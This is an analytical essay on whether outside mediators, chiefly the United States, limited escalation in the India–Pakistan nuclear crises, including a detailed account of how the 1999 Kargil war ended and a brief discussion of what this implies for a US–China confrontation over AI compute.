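# Third-party mediation in crises between nuclear rivals, and what it implies for a US–China clash over AI compute

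## What is the claim that outside mediators limit escalation?

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In 1999, 2001–02, 2019 and 2025 they fought or came close to it, and each time the violence stayed far below full-scale war. The United States and other countries intervened in each crisis before it ended. Many officials and scholars argue that these interventions kept the violence limited.

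A third party is a state or body that is not fighting but tries to influence how a crisis between two others ends. Mediation, in the broad sense used here, is any third-party help in ending a crisis, from carrying messages to pressing the two sides with threats and rewards. Nuclear rivals are two hostile states that both have nuclear weapons, such as India and Pakistan.

### Kashmir and the two arsenals

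India and Pakistan quarrel mainly over Kashmir, a Himalayan territory that both have claimed since they became independent in 1947. Each controls a part, and armed insurgents resist Indian rule in India's part, according to a primer in the Daily Herald. The two countries fought wars in 1947–48, 1965 and 1971 without settling the dispute, although Pakistan lost its eastern wing, now Bangladesh, in the last one. A military line, the Line of Control, divides the two parts of Kashmir. Even in nominal peacetime, artillery duels that killed ten people in a day were common there, according to *The Kargil Conflict*, an encyclopedia entry.

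In 1972 India and Pakistan signed the Simla Agreement, which commits them to settle their differences bilaterally. India has since maintained that this commitment ended an older United Nations process based on resolutions from 1948 and 1949. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reports that India cites the clause whenever anyone proposes a mediator for Kashmir. Pakistan, the weaker of the two, wants outside involvement. South Asian Voices, the Stimson Center's online magazine, notes that Pakistan has long tried to draw international attention to the dispute, especially from Washington and Beijing.

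In practice, India rejects less outside involvement than its declarations suggest. The political scientist Christopher Clary points out in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) that India has often accepted temporary foreign help in a crisis, especially from the United States, while resisting any intervention in the Kashmir dispute. The former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood, in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026), draws the same distinction between managing a conflict and resolving it. The claim that outside mediators limit escalation is only about managing crises, not settling the Kashmir dispute.

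India and Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests made a large war more dangerous but did not end the smaller violence between them. Sood cites an estimate that each state now has roughly 160 to 180 warheads. India has a no-first-use policy, while Pakistan keeps first use open because it regards its conventional forces as inferior. According to a foreword published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2012), the 1999 Kargil fighting made it clear that nuclear weapons might not dampen the competition at all. In Sood's reading, Pakistan's army saw the arsenal as cover for limited attempts to change the territorial status quo. India then looked for conventional reprisals that would hurt Pakistan without provoking a nuclear response.

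### The four crises

| Crisis | Trigger | Dates | Highest level of force | Deaths in the crisis | Main outside actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kargil | Pakistani soldiers occupied heights on the Indian side of the Line of Control | May–July 1999 | Infantry and artillery battles; Indian air strikes confined to India's side of the line | 527 Indian soldiers; Pakistan admits 453 of its own | United States; also China and the G8 |
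| Standoff of 2001–02 | Attack on India's parliament, 13 December 2001 | December 2001–October 2002 | Mobilisation of nearly a million soldiers; artillery fire across the Line of Control | No battle; 798 Indian casualties, by India's count | United States; also the United Kingdom |
| Pulwama and Balakot | Car bomb that killed 40 Indian paramilitary police, 14 February 2019 | February 2019 | Indian air strike inside Pakistan, then air combat | Disputed | United States; also China |
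| Four-day conflict | Gunmen killed 26 tourists at Pahalgam, 22 April 2025 | 7–10 May 2025 | Cruise missiles, conventionally armed ballistic missiles, drones | Fewer than 200 | United States; smaller roles for others |

Some of these numbers are uncertain. The Kargil figures come from The National Interest's *Showdown at Kargil* (2021) and add up to 980, just under the 1,000 battle deaths political scientists usually require to call a conflict a war. *The Kargil Conflict* puts the total closer to 700, while EBSCO's *Kargil War* gives a range of 400 to 4,000 for Pakistan's losses alone. For 2019, The Cipher Brief counts 40 dead in the car bombing, and Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, count 44. The 2025 toll is Clary's estimate for both sides combined, and more than 50 of those people died in firing near the Line of Control rather than in the missile strikes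 that drew most of the attention.

Two other crises are useful for comparison. In November 2008 gunmen from Pakistan killed 174 people in Mumbai, and India did not strike back. In September 2016, after an attack on an army camp at Uri, India announced that its special forces had raided targets across the Line of Control. Pakistan denied that any raid took place.

### Escalation, ceilings and off-ramps

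Escalation is an increase in the violence or scope of a conflict, such as the use of heavier weapons, attacks on more sensitive targets, or fighting in new territory. Strategists often picture it as a ladder, and India's strikes on Pakistan in May 2025 went up it in three steps. On 7 May India hit nine sites that it described as terrorist infrastructure and did not target Pakistan's military. Over the next two days it attacked air-defence radars, and on the last night it struck air bases. Opponents may disagree about what counts as a step up, and Clary thinks that each side sometimes mistook for escalation what the other had meant as a proportionate reply.

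An escalation ceiling is the level of violence above which a crisis does not rise, whatever the cause. Observers identify the ceiling after the event, and several things could have caused it. Fear of nuclear retaliation is the obvious candidate, but leaders may also have wanted little to begin with or lacked the means to do more. For example, Sood encountered a school of thought in Delhi that held that India could not have hit the militants' headquarters in 2008 without killing bystanders. Pressure from a third party is another possible cause.

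The limit on escalation between India and Pakistan has also risen. In 1999 India forbade its aircraft to cross the Line of Control. In 2019 Indian aircraft bombed a hilltop near Balakot, in Pakistan proper, and in 2025 Indian missiles hit towns in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland, in India's deepest attacks there since 1971.

An off-ramp is a way for both sides to stop fighting on terms that each can accept politically. Leaders who have promised their public a victory find it hard to stop without one, so an off-ramp usually includes something that each side can present as a success. In 1999 Pakistan's government said that Kashmiri militants had withdrawn in response to its appeal, which kept up the pretence that its own soldiers had never been there. In 2025 India and Pakistan both declared victory. Rivals can create an off-ramp with or without outside help, so the existence of one does not show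 that a mediator was responsible.

### Three claims that are often run together

Accounts of these crises tend to credit several causes at once. BASIC, a British nuclear policy think tank, attributes the avoidance of total war in 2025 to both timely mediation and Pakistan's quick retaliation. A New Statesman article (2025) credits fear of a wider war and appeals from Washington and Beijing with calming an earlier clash. These explanations may well be accurate, but they combine claims that need different evidence and point to different policies.

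The claim that outsiders stopped the fighting means that India or Pakistan would have gone further without them. Moeed Yusuf, who later became Pakistan's national security adviser, gives the fullest version in *Brokering Peace in Nuclear Environments* (2018). In his theory of brokered bargaining, regional nuclear rivals in a crisis bargain with each other and with a stronger third party at once. Each would like to press for everything it wants, but neither can risk defying the third party outright, which could tip the crisis against it. Yusuf argues that India held back at Kargil largely to keep international goodwill, so that the major powers would make Pakistan withdraw, even though the conflict looks like a textbook limited war contained by nuclear deterrence.

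Strong evidence for this claim would be a case in which a government had decided to start or continue an attack, an outsider made a specific threat, offer or promise, and the government changed course because of it. Yusuf and Zeb come close to describing such a case. They write that India planned a commando operation for January 2002 and then called it off, and that India directly altered its choices in response to American demands during that crisis. Indian records giving the reason for the cancellation would be better evidence than the order of events, which proves little because outsiders intervene hardest when the danger is greatest, and that is also when the rivals have the most reason to stop on their own.

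Sood comes close to the rival view, that India and Pakistan would have stopped anyway. He writes that after the initial terrorist violence, leaders on both sides managed escalation rather adeptly and showed more nuclear restraint than Western commentators recognise. Daniel Markey of the Stimson Center, quoted in South Asian Voices on the 2025 fighting, thinks Washington played an important part in ending it but used neither coercion nor incentives, since neither side was aiming for a real war. Restraint that came before the foreign telephone calls would support the rival view. It could include limits written into the first orders, a stopping point announced in advance and then kept, or working contact between the two armies. The natural channel for such contact is the hotline between the Indian and Pakistani directors-general of military operations (DGMOs). It went unused in 2001–02, but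 the officers agreed the ceasefire over it in 2025.

A crisis that faded with no outsider involved would be an even better test of the claim, and the 2016 crisis between India and Pakistan comes closest. India did not tell the United States about its raids beforehand, and Yusuf and Zeb credit Pakistan's own denial of the raids with keeping the crisis from growing. But American officials confirmed to Pakistan that India meant to go no further, so the United States was still involved.

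The view that the rivals would have stopped anyway also doesn't explain why they would have. *Conditional restraint*, from Stanford University's centre for international security (CISAC), denies that Kargil was a case of nuclear deterrence at all. The reason matters because the restraint might carry over to a quarrel with higher stakes if leaders held back for fear of nuclear war, but might not if they held back because their aims were limited.

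One claim is that the rivals fought only because they expected someone to stop them. Economists call this moral hazard: taking more risk in the expectation that someone else will limit the damage, as a fully insured driver may park less carefully. Yusuf's book lists it among the dangers of brokered bargaining, and the Indian and Pakistani accounts partly agree about it. Sood writes that Pakistan's nuclear signals are meant to bring in the United States and China. Yusuf and Zeb concede that risk-taking is always partly a way to make intervention urgent, and they suspect that after 2016 India also relied on Washington to restrain its opponent.

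Leaders may want a mediator once a crisis has begun without having started it in the belief that one would come. Supporting the strong version of the claim, that both sides escalated only because they expected outside intervention, would require plans or memoirs showing that leaders counted on it before they acted, or a pattern of bolder moves when the mediator seemed reliable and more cautious ones when it did not. That pattern is not obvious. On 8 May 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, said publicly that the war between India and Pakistan was none of America's business, and the heaviest strikes came the following night. A weaker version, in which the prospect of intervention made both sides somewhat bolder, is easier to believe.

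More than one of these three claims can be true. Outsiders may have stopped the fighting and, by doing so reliably, encouraged the next round, since expecting rescue makes sense only if rescue tends to work. The answer may also differ from one crisis to the next. The people best placed to know have an interest in the answer. American presidents like to be able to say they prevented a nuclear war. Pakistan's policy is to bring outsiders in and India's is to keep them out, and the accounts by Yusuf and by Sood each lean towards the policy of the author's own country.

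### The bearing on the United States and China

Some writers take past clashes between nuclear powers as evidence that the United States and China could also keep a fight limited. Rajan Menon argues in the New Statesman that nuclear states avoid nuclear war and, if they do fight, try to keep the war small. He extends this logic to Washington and Beijing, though he grants that it is no iron law. The same assumption matters for a possible clash over AI compute, the chips, data centres and power supply used to train and run AI models. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage rival projects. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend it as a ladder of graded steps, which works only if both sides can stop partway up. Delaney, in *Crucial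 Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, likewise expects early, small-scale sabotage to leave time for negotiation. There is little historical evidence to support these hopes. Clary counts only three cases of serious, deadly fighting between nuclear states: the Soviet–Chinese border clashes of 1969, Kargil in 1999, and the four-day India–Pakistan conflict of 2025. In the last two, the United States, which was stronger than either side, pressed both to stop. No stronger power exists to press the United States and China, and a review of Yusuf's book in South Asian Voices notes that his model is hard to apply when the United States is itself a party. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI strength is much harder to count than missiles, so each side might enter a war expecting to win. If American pressure limited the fighting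 in 1999 and 2025, those crises are poor evidence that Washington and Beijing could limit a war by themselves.

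## What can a third party do that two rivals cannot?

War harms both sides, so both would have been better off agreeing beforehand to the terms that end it. Political scientists therefore often treat war as a failure of bargaining and ask what stops rivals from striking the deal by themselves. Beardsley (2006), in *Politics by Means Other than War*, a dissertation on international mediation, names the two obstacles that researchers stress most: each side knows things about its own willingness to fight that the other does not, and neither can be sure that the other will keep its word. In a crisis, the two sides may also have stopped talking, their leaders may face punishment at home for backing down, or one side may think that another round of conflict is worth it. Each of a mediator's five functions deals with one of these obstacles.

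### Five obstacles and five functions

The simplest thing a third party can do is relay messages. If it is in contact with both capitals, it can carry proposals between governments that refuse to speak to each other, and it can suggest a compromise that neither wants to be seen proposing. But rivals can come to depend on this help. A South Asian Voices review of Yusuf's book argues that outside intervention leads India and Pakistan to undervalue crisis arrangements of their own.

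Restoring contact does not make either side believe what it hears. A government that would back down has as much reason to sound determined as one that would fight, so an enemy discounts any government's claim that it will fight. In the game-theoretic paper *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2003) points out that sending the same claims through a mediator does not make them more credible, because a government that would bluff its enemy would bluff the mediator too. A mediator can supply useful information only if it has knowledge of its own, such as intelligence about how ready each side is to fight, and the rivals trust what it tells them.

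Third, a mediator can give leaders political cover to stop. A leader who halts an attack at a powerful friend's request can share the blame if the result disappoints, or cite the request as proof that compromise was prudent. In *Pain, pressure and political cover*, Beardsley (2010) studied international crises since the First World War and found that mediation was more likely when seeking peace was politically riskier for leaders at home.

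Sometimes the rivals understand each other well enough and still prefer to fight. A third party can then help if it has leverage, meaning it can reward or punish the rivals enough to change what they do. In an extreme case from Beardsley's dissertation, the Libyan leader Muammar Qaddafi mediated between North and South Yemen in 1972. He reportedly offered both delegations money if they reached an agreement and threatened to hold their leaders captive if they did not.

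The remaining obstacle is that each side doubts the other will keep its promises. A government may accept a ceasefire now and break it once it has rearmed, and an opponent who foresees this has reason to keep fighting. A third party can guarantee the terms by threatening to punish whoever breaks them, or verify compliance by watching for violations. In Yusuf's account of the 2001–02 standoff, for instance, the United States guaranteed Pakistan's promises to curb militants crossing into India.

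### The cost of stopping

An example with illustrative figures shows how political cover alone can end a fight. Two governments have exchanged strikes, and each leader must choose between stopping and fighting another round. A leader who stops unprompted loses 6 points, because opponents at home will call it surrender. A leader who fights another round loses 4, counting lives, money and risk. A leader who stops at a mediator's request loses only 2. For simplicity, these losses don't depend on what the other side does.

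Without a mediator, each leader would lose 6 by stopping and 4 by fighting on, so both fight on and lose a combined 8. With a mediator, each would lose only 2 by stopping, so both stop and lose a combined 4. Each leader needed a reason for stopping that their own public would accept. A better hotline would not have helped, since neither had misunderstood the other.

The result depends on how costly the next round would be:

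| Cost of another round | Without a mediator (stopping costs 6) | With a mediator (stopping costs 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both fight on | Both fight on |
| 4 | Both fight on | Both stop |
| 7 | Both stop | Both stop |

The mediator changes the outcome only in the middle row. In the bottom row, the leaders would have stopped anyway, perhaps because they feared nuclear war, but an observer would still see a mediator arrive and the fighting end. Beardsley found a similar pattern in real crises. More damaging fighting made mediation more common, but leaders facing very heavy damage seemed to need less political cover for concessions.

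Cover also has drawbacks. An Indian government that has always rejected outside mediation may lose face by accepting it openly, and if that pushed the 2 above 4, the mediator would be useless. It therefore has good reason to take the help and deny that it did. A leader who expects an easy way out may also be readier to start a crisis, which is the moral hazard problem again.

### Bias, belief and leverage

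Many diplomats think a mediator has to be neutral. Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state who tried to prevent the Falklands War in 1982, agreed, although he admitted that his sympathies were with Britain. After Argentina seized the islands, Haig sent an envoy to tell its ruler, General Galtieri, that the British would fight. Galtieri answered that they would not, but Britain did go to war.

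Kydd contrasts this with June 1999, when NATO was bombing Serbia over Kosovo. The Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin met the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic in Belgrade, and a Russian source said afterwards that Moscow had told Milosevic to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Kydd argues that the warning was credible because Russia favoured Serbia and so had no wish to frighten it into needless concessions. Haig wanted Argentina to withdraw, so he would have said that Britain would fight even if he didn't believe it.

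More surprisingly, the same suspicion applies to a neutral mediator. In Kydd's model, one player holds 60 per cent of a disputed prize and must decide how much to offer a challenger. The holder thinks there is an even chance that the challenger is willing to fight for a larger share. A mediator has information about whether the challenger is willing to fight, and that information is right 60 per cent of the time.

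Suppose this information suggests that the challenger is bluffing. If the mediator reports it honestly and the holder believes it, then with Kydd's illustrative values the holder offers half the prize, and the mediator estimates a 20 per cent chance of war. If the mediator instead claims that the challenger is probably ready to fight, the holder offers about 58 per cent and the chance of war drops to about 3 per cent. A mediator that cares only about preventing war will therefore exaggerate the danger. The holder expects this, so it ignores the warning even when it is true. With the same values, a mediator does better by being honest only if it cares about the holder's share at least three-quarters as much as the holder does. An extreme partisan of the holder cannot help either, because it would hide real danger to avoid concessions.

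The evidence for Kydd's theory is weaker than its logic. Kydd cites a study by Christopher Gelpi of crises between 1918 and 1988, in which challengers did worse when the mediator was their own ally. That fits the idea that a friendly mediator can persuade a state to give way. But an ally can also threaten to withdraw its support, so the result doesn't show whether challengers gave way because they believed the mediator or because they feared losing its support. Kydd also acknowledges a rival account of 1999, in which Russia no longer shared Serbia's aims and the invasion threat mattered little.

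Because a single mediator can't lean toward both sides of a dispute, one option is a team whose members lean toward different sides. Wilkenfeld and Quinn (2019) report this idea, from the peace researcher Isak Svensson, with some sympathy in *From Crisis Management to Conflict Resolution in Mediated International Crises*. In South Asia, China might advise Pakistan while the United States advises India. They also cite a finding that additional mediators make coordination and agreement less likely, so the team would have to work closely together.

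Other scholars focus more on a mediator's power over the parties than on its credibility. Saadia Touval and William Zartman, whom Kydd quotes, regard mediation as power politics and call leverage "the ticket to mediation". They argue that mediators nearly always have their own interests and can succeed despite them. Thomas Princen distinguishes neutral mediators, which are weak and impartial, from principal mediators, which are powerful and have a stake in the result. A neutral mediator can carry messages and provide political cover, but it usually takes a principal to apply pressure or offer guarantees.

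A powerful third party can also exploit doubt about whose side it would take. Timothy Crawford, an American political scientist, calls this pivotal deterrence. The third party tries to hold back both rivals at once, whereas ordinary deterrence protects one state by threatening its enemy. Neither rival can count on the third party's support in a war, and each must fear that it will help the other. The threat weakens if a rival can turn to another powerful state for support.

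Under pivotal deterrence, a mediator can better restrain both sides by keeping its loyalties obscure, but on Kydd's argument it should make its loyalties plain if it wants one side to believe its warnings. In South Asia, the United States has been better placed to pressure either side than to persuade it. Yusuf writes in *A New Look at Crisis Management in South Asia* (2018) that neither India nor Pakistan trusted the United States as an impartial broker, but both worked with it because they believed it could change their opponent's behaviour.

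### How brokered bargaining works

Yusuf's theory of brokered bargaining combines these ideas to explain crises between regional nuclear powers. It builds on Crawford's work, according to another review in South Asian Voices. The process starts when fear of nuclear war draws in a third party, often uninvited.

From then on each rival is signalling to two audiences. It moves troops or threatens to strike to show its enemy resolve, but it also limits what it does and stresses its patience to show the third party prudence. Each audience also sees the signals meant for the other, so a threat that impresses the enemy may seem reckless to the third party, and a concession meant for the third party may look like weakness to the enemy.

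The third party puts de-escalation above its other aims in the region, including any preference about who wins. It offers rewards and threatens penalties, but tries not to alienate either rival completely, because it needs both to keep listening. Reassuring one rival can undercut a warning to the other, so the third party stays ambiguous and sometimes withholds information. The rivals alternate between raising the risk of war and deferring to the third party's wishes. Each hopes that restraint will earn it outside help in getting something from the other.

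The aftermath of the Mumbai attacks in November 2008 is the clearest case. India threatened military action at times but, in Yusuf's account, relied almost entirely on the United States to get what it wanted. Washington pressed Pakistan to act against militants with suspected links to the attack, while leaving it options, and used the results to placate India. Pranab Mukherjee, then India's foreign minister, told a senior American official that Pakistan was taking the few steps it did because of Washington. Pakistan deeply distrusted the Americans by then but kept dealing with them.

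Yusuf lists four conditions for this to work. The United States had to be willing to take the lead. Other outsiders, including China and Russia, had to support its diplomacy or at least not compete with it, so that India and Pakistan could not play one against another. Everyone involved had to set aside larger security interests until the crisis had passed. And the United States needed working channels to both governments.

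All four depend on a further assumption, that one state is much stronger than the rest. Yusuf thinks the model would still hold if another country replaced the United States as the strongest. It is less likely to hold in a world of several competing great powers, since each might see a crisis as a chance to gain on the others. Yusuf raised this worry himself in 2018, and also asked whether the United States would lose leverage over Pakistan as it grew closer to India. He still expected fear of nuclear war to push outsiders towards cooperation.

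Yusuf's evidence is limited. His book tests the theory on three crises, those of 1999, 2001–02 and 2008, and none of them became a major war. According to The Wire, an Indian news site, the ideas first appeared in a paper he wrote in 2003 about the 2001–02 standoff. Because that case helped produce the theory, its good fit with the theory is weak evidence.

### Evidence from a century of crises

Statistical studies compare many more cases. Most rely on the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project, a catalogue of crises since 1918. A situation counts as a crisis when a government perceives a threat to its basic values, has limited time to respond and thinks violence is more likely than usual.

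*Mediating International Crises* (Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues, 2003) combined these records with experiments on human subjects. In the historical data, mediated crises more often involved compromise and ended in agreement, and they tended towards lower tension in the long run. The experiments also linked mediation to agreement, as well as to shorter crises and greater satisfaction with the outcome. Researchers could decide which simulated crises had a mediator, which they cannot do with historical ones, but the participants did not face voters or the threat of a missile attack.

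In his dissertation, Beardsley used a simple model of 432 ICB cases to estimate that mediation raised the probability of a crisis ending in a formal agreement (a treaty, armistice or ceasefire) by 32 percentage points. The estimate rose to 36 points when he controlled for the circumstances that attract mediators.

Those controls matter because mediators do not enter crises at random. President Jimmy Carter brokered peace terms between Egypt and Israel at Camp David in 1978, but his efforts may have mattered less than the outcome suggests. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had already visited Jerusalem the year before, and neither government wanted high-profile talks unless success was possible. The war in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 1998 to 2002, where a series of mediators failed, makes mediation look less effective than it is. Seven states and several rebel groups were fighting,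 and some had reason to use talks to play for time, so even a very good mediator would probably have struggled.

Beardsley found that mediators were less likely to appear when a crisis had many bargaining problems. Those crises were also more likely to need a formal agreement to end, so a simple comparison of mediated and unmediated crises understated what mediators achieved. Wilkenfeld and Quinn, summarising later research, conclude instead that mediators tend to enter the most intractable conflicts, which would also make mediation look weaker than it is.

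The size of the effect is also uncertain. In a second database of 1,338 conflict phases, Beardsley's estimate rose from 11 to 43 percentage points when he changed the statistical model to allow for selection. Mediation appears helpful in both versions, but the estimates differ too much to rely on either number. No model can fully capture a leader's private decision to wind a crisis down, which would make both mediation and agreement more likely.

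The general results may also overstate how well mediation works in South Asia. Wilkenfeld and Quinn found that between 1918 and 2015 mediators did more to reduce violence in crises that belonged to a long-running rivalry. When they split the period, however, they found this advantage only during the Cold War, and every India–Pakistan crisis since the 1998 tests came later. Their preliminary figures for 1990–2015 also suggest that proxies, armed groups that fight on a state's behalf, make formal agreements harder to reach. Mediation was about twice as likely in crises with proxies (69 per cent, against 35 per cent without), but a formal agreement was much less likely (13 per cent, against 35 per cent). Militant attacks set off most of the recent crises between India and Pakistan, although how far Pakistan controlled the attackers is disputed.

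Mediators can help the parties communicate (facilitation), propose terms (formulation), or use threats and rewards (manipulation). In *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes*, Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues (2006) compared these styles in ICB crises from 1918 to 2001. Manipulation did most to produce formal agreements and calm the immediate crisis, while facilitation did most to reduce tension in the longer run. They concluded that mediators should combine styles.

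Agreements that depend on outside pressure may not last. Beardsley argued in *Agreement without peace?* (2008) that a mediator creates artificial incentives to settle. As the mediator's influence fades and the parties' demands change, the agreement can be less durable than one they would have reached alone. He found support for this in crises from 1918 to 2001.

In *Sticks and carrots for peace*, Ruhe and Volg (2021) re-examined the published evidence and reached a different conclusion. Peace was more likely to last after manipulative mediation than after no mediation, although this advantage shrank and was no longer statistically significant after several years. Mediation without threats or rewards had no apparent effect on stability. Beardsley replied in *Clarifying the mediation dilemma* (2021), accepting that these lighter forms of mediation did less for stability than he had first found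 but defending his way of measuring risk over time.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Ruhe and Volg looked at the share of crises still at peace after a given number of years. Beardsley's original analysis tracked the hazard, meaning the risk that peace breaks down in a given year if it has held until then. A mediator's pressure could make the early years so safe that more settlements survive to the fifth year, even while the hazard rises each year. On that reading, a forceful mediator can bring several quieter years, but the rivals still have to settle the dispute or find a new source of restraint before the mediator's influence runs out.

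## How did the Kargil war of 1999 end?

Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, agreed to end the Kargil war at a meeting with President Bill Clinton in Washington on 4 July 1999. Sharif promised to withdraw and got very little in return. Two American officials who took part later described the day in detail, so it is fairly clear how Clinton pressured Sharif. It is less clear how much this mattered, because India was already winning the battle.

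### The fighting

In February 1999 Sharif hosted the Indian prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, in Lahore, and they agreed to settle their disputes, including Kashmir, through direct talks. Meanwhile, Pakistan's army was preparing to seize mountains near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control. Both armies usually left their forward posts there empty in winter. Before the Indians came back, soldiers of Pakistan's Northern Light Infantry dug in on heights overlooking the highway between Srinagar and Leh.

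Peter Lavoy, an American intelligence official, edited *Asymmetric Warfare in South Asia*, a study of the war by Indian, Pakistani and American contributors. In his chapter, *Why Kargil did not produce general war* (2009), he writes that Pakistan's planners thought of the operation as limited and tactical. They expected to present India with a fait accompli, and relied on threats, foreign pressure and Indian restraint to avert a wider war. Arun Prakash, a former head of India's navy, summarises another chapter in his *Book Review* (2010). It describes how four generals, including the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, did the initial planning without the Foreign Office, the air force or even their own director-general of military operations. None of the four was responsible for judging how foreign governments would react.

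The Indians discovered the intruders in May, when gunmen on the peaks ambushed a patrol about five miles into India's side of the line. Officials in Delhi took several weeks to realise that they were facing trained soldiers rather than Kashmiri militants. India then brought up infantry and artillery, and on 26 May sent its air force into combat for the first time since 1971. Some 300 guns fired about 5,000 shells a day.

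Because India decided to stay on its own side of the line, its soldiers had to attack uphill, at 12,000 to 17,000 feet, and could not cross to cut the enemy's supply routes more easily. Lavoy notes that India did not even strike Pakistani military positions on the other side. In *Military operations in the Kargil conflict* (2009), another chapter of the Lavoy volume, John Gill writes that both sides deliberately confined the combat to one stretch of the line. They still came close to an accident on 24 June, when Indian aircraft may have been moments from bombing a place where Sharif and Musharraf were visiting troops.

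By the end of June Pakistan's high command knew it had lost the initiative, according to a review in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, of Nasim Zehra's history of the war. Indian aircraft and guns had disrupted an overstretched supply line, and the soldiers on the peaks were short of food and ammunition. Indian troops took the summit of Tiger Hill, one of the most important positions, on the day Sharif met Clinton, but Pakistani soldiers still held other heights.

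### Pakistan's isolation

The United States sided with India early on the main issue. Strobe Talbott, then deputy secretary of state, describes the diplomacy in *Back from nuclear brink* (2004), which he adapted from his memoir. In the first week of June, Clinton wrote to both prime ministers, making Pakistan's withdrawal a precondition for any settlement. He repeated this by telephone in mid-June. American officials also announced that most of the roughly 700 men who had crossed the Line of Control belonged to Pakistan's army, which contradicted Pakistan's claim that only Kashmiri militants were fighting.

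Other governments took a similar position. At their summit in Cologne on 20 June, the G8 countries blamed the fighting on armed intruders who had violated the Line of Control and called for the line to be restored, though they did not name Pakistan. Sharif then flew to Beijing, but China, Pakistan's closest partner, advised him to calm the situation and offered no support for the operation. Pakistan therefore had no other major power to turn to when Washington pressed it.

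Clinton sent General Anthony Zinni, who commanded American forces in the Middle East and Pakistan, to Islamabad on 24 and 25 June. In his memoir *Battle Ready* (2004), Zinni says he warned Pakistan's leaders that keeping their troops at Kargil could bring nuclear war on their country. By his account, none of them disputed this, but they feared the humiliation of backing down. He offered a meeting with Clinton, to be announced only after Pakistan withdrew, and says Sharif eventually ordered the withdrawal. The later American accounts make that hard to accept in full, since Sharif was still bargaining over terms in July.

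According to Talbott, the administration also let it be known that it would hold up a $100 million International Monetary Fund (IMF) loan unless Pakistan pulled back. Pakistan had been short of foreign currency since the sanctions that followed its 1998 nuclear tests, and it depended on the IMF.

Pakistan's leaders had not foreseen such isolation. For *Limited Conflicts Under the Nuclear Umbrella*, Tellis, Fair and Medby (2001) studied mainly Indian and Pakistani sources and interviewed officials in both countries. They concluded that the main lesson Pakistan drew from the war was that such operations do it serious political harm, especially to its reputation abroad.

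### The meeting at Blair House

Sharif called Clinton on 2 July to plead with him to intervene personally, and again the next day to say that he was coming to Washington. Clinton told him not to come unless he was ready to announce an unconditional withdrawal. Sharif came anyway. He brought his wife and children, which the Americans took as a sign that he might be afraid to go home.

Bruce Riedel, Clinton's special assistant for South Asia, took notes at the private talks between Clinton and Sharif. He published his account in 2002, and Dawn quoted it at length. Prince Bandar bin Sultan, the Saudi ambassador, met Sharif at the airport in place of an American official and, on the drive to Blair House, the president's guest house, urged him to withdraw. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, had also contacted Sharif to press for withdrawal.

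Talbott expected Sharif to ask for a ceasefire followed by US-sponsored negotiations. That would have left Pakistani soldiers on the heights while the two sides discussed Kashmir, so Pakistan would have gained from the occupation. To prevent this, Clinton's advisers prepared two press statements, one praising Sharif as a peacemaker for restoring the Line of Control and the other blaming him for the crisis and any escalation that followed.

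At the meeting, Clinton demanded a full withdrawal with nothing in exchange. Sharif said he had spent a month trying to get a deal from Vajpayee that would let Pakistan leave with some dignity. He showed Clinton an informal paper that he said India had accepted and then rejected. By Talbott's account, Sharif went pale when Clinton replied that the hostile statement was ready for that evening's news and would also describe Pakistan's support for terrorists in Afghanistan and India.

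After about 90 minutes the leaders took a break, and Clinton's staff rewrote the friendlier statement using some language from Sharif's paper. Sharif read it several times and consulted his team. He then accepted it with one added sentence, according to Rajghatta (2002), who summarised Riedel's paper for the Times of India. The sentence committed Clinton to take a personal interest in reviving the India–Pakistan talks once both sides again respected the line.

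The published text, Clinton's *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif of Pakistan* (1999), is milder than the American recollections of it. Riedel and Talbott both quote a sentence in which the prime minister agrees to take "concrete and immediate steps" to restore the Line of Control. The published version says only that "concrete steps will be taken", with no mention of who will take them or how soon. It also does not mention Pakistani soldiers. But it does place a ceasefire after those steps, the order Sharif had hoped to reverse, and it names direct talks with India as the best forum for resolving the Kashmir dispute.

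That vagueness helped Sharif. At the White House's *Press Briefing by Senior Administration Official* (1999), reporters asked repeatedly whether Pakistan alone would withdraw and whether Sharif had admitted having troops at Kargil. The officials said they understood that the forces across the line would leave, but would not say what Sharif had admitted. This let Pakistan retreat while still denying that its soldiers had been there.

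On 11 July the two armies' directors-general of military operations met at the border to arrange the withdrawal. Skirmishes continued afterwards, and most accounts date the end of the war to 26 July.

### Reports of nuclear preparations

The most disputed part of the American account is the claim that Pakistan was preparing nuclear weapons. Talbott writes that the administration learned the day before the meeting that Pakistan might be readying its nuclear forces for deployment, and that more disturbing reports arrived overnight. Riedel advised Clinton to raise the matter only when Sharif was away from his aides, particularly his foreign secretary, whom the Americans considered close to military intelligence. Clinton then asked Sharif whether he knew that his army was preparing nuclear-armed missiles.

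Talbott writes that Sharif was genuinely surprised, while Riedel writes that he seemed taken aback and said only that India was probably doing the same. Both report that he denied giving any such order.

In *American diplomacy and the 1999 Kargil Summit at Blair House* (2009), Riedel described Talbott's account as entirely consistent with his own, including on the nuclear reports. Their agreement is good evidence that the White House received alarming intelligence, but weaker evidence that the intelligence was right, since both men worked for the same president and relied on the same reports.

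Musharraf denied the claim. In a passage Prakash quotes, he wrote that Pakistan's nuclear capability was not yet operational in 1999, because exploding a device is different from being able to deploy a force in the field. Musharraf had led the army into the operation, so he had reason to play down the danger. But Prakash, who helped oversee India's nuclear forces a few years later, found the point convincing. He doubts that either country had the command systems or trained personnel to use nuclear weapons a year after the tests. Timothy Hoyt, in his chapter on the nuclear side of the war in the Lavoy volume, concluded that neither country deployed nuclear weapons.

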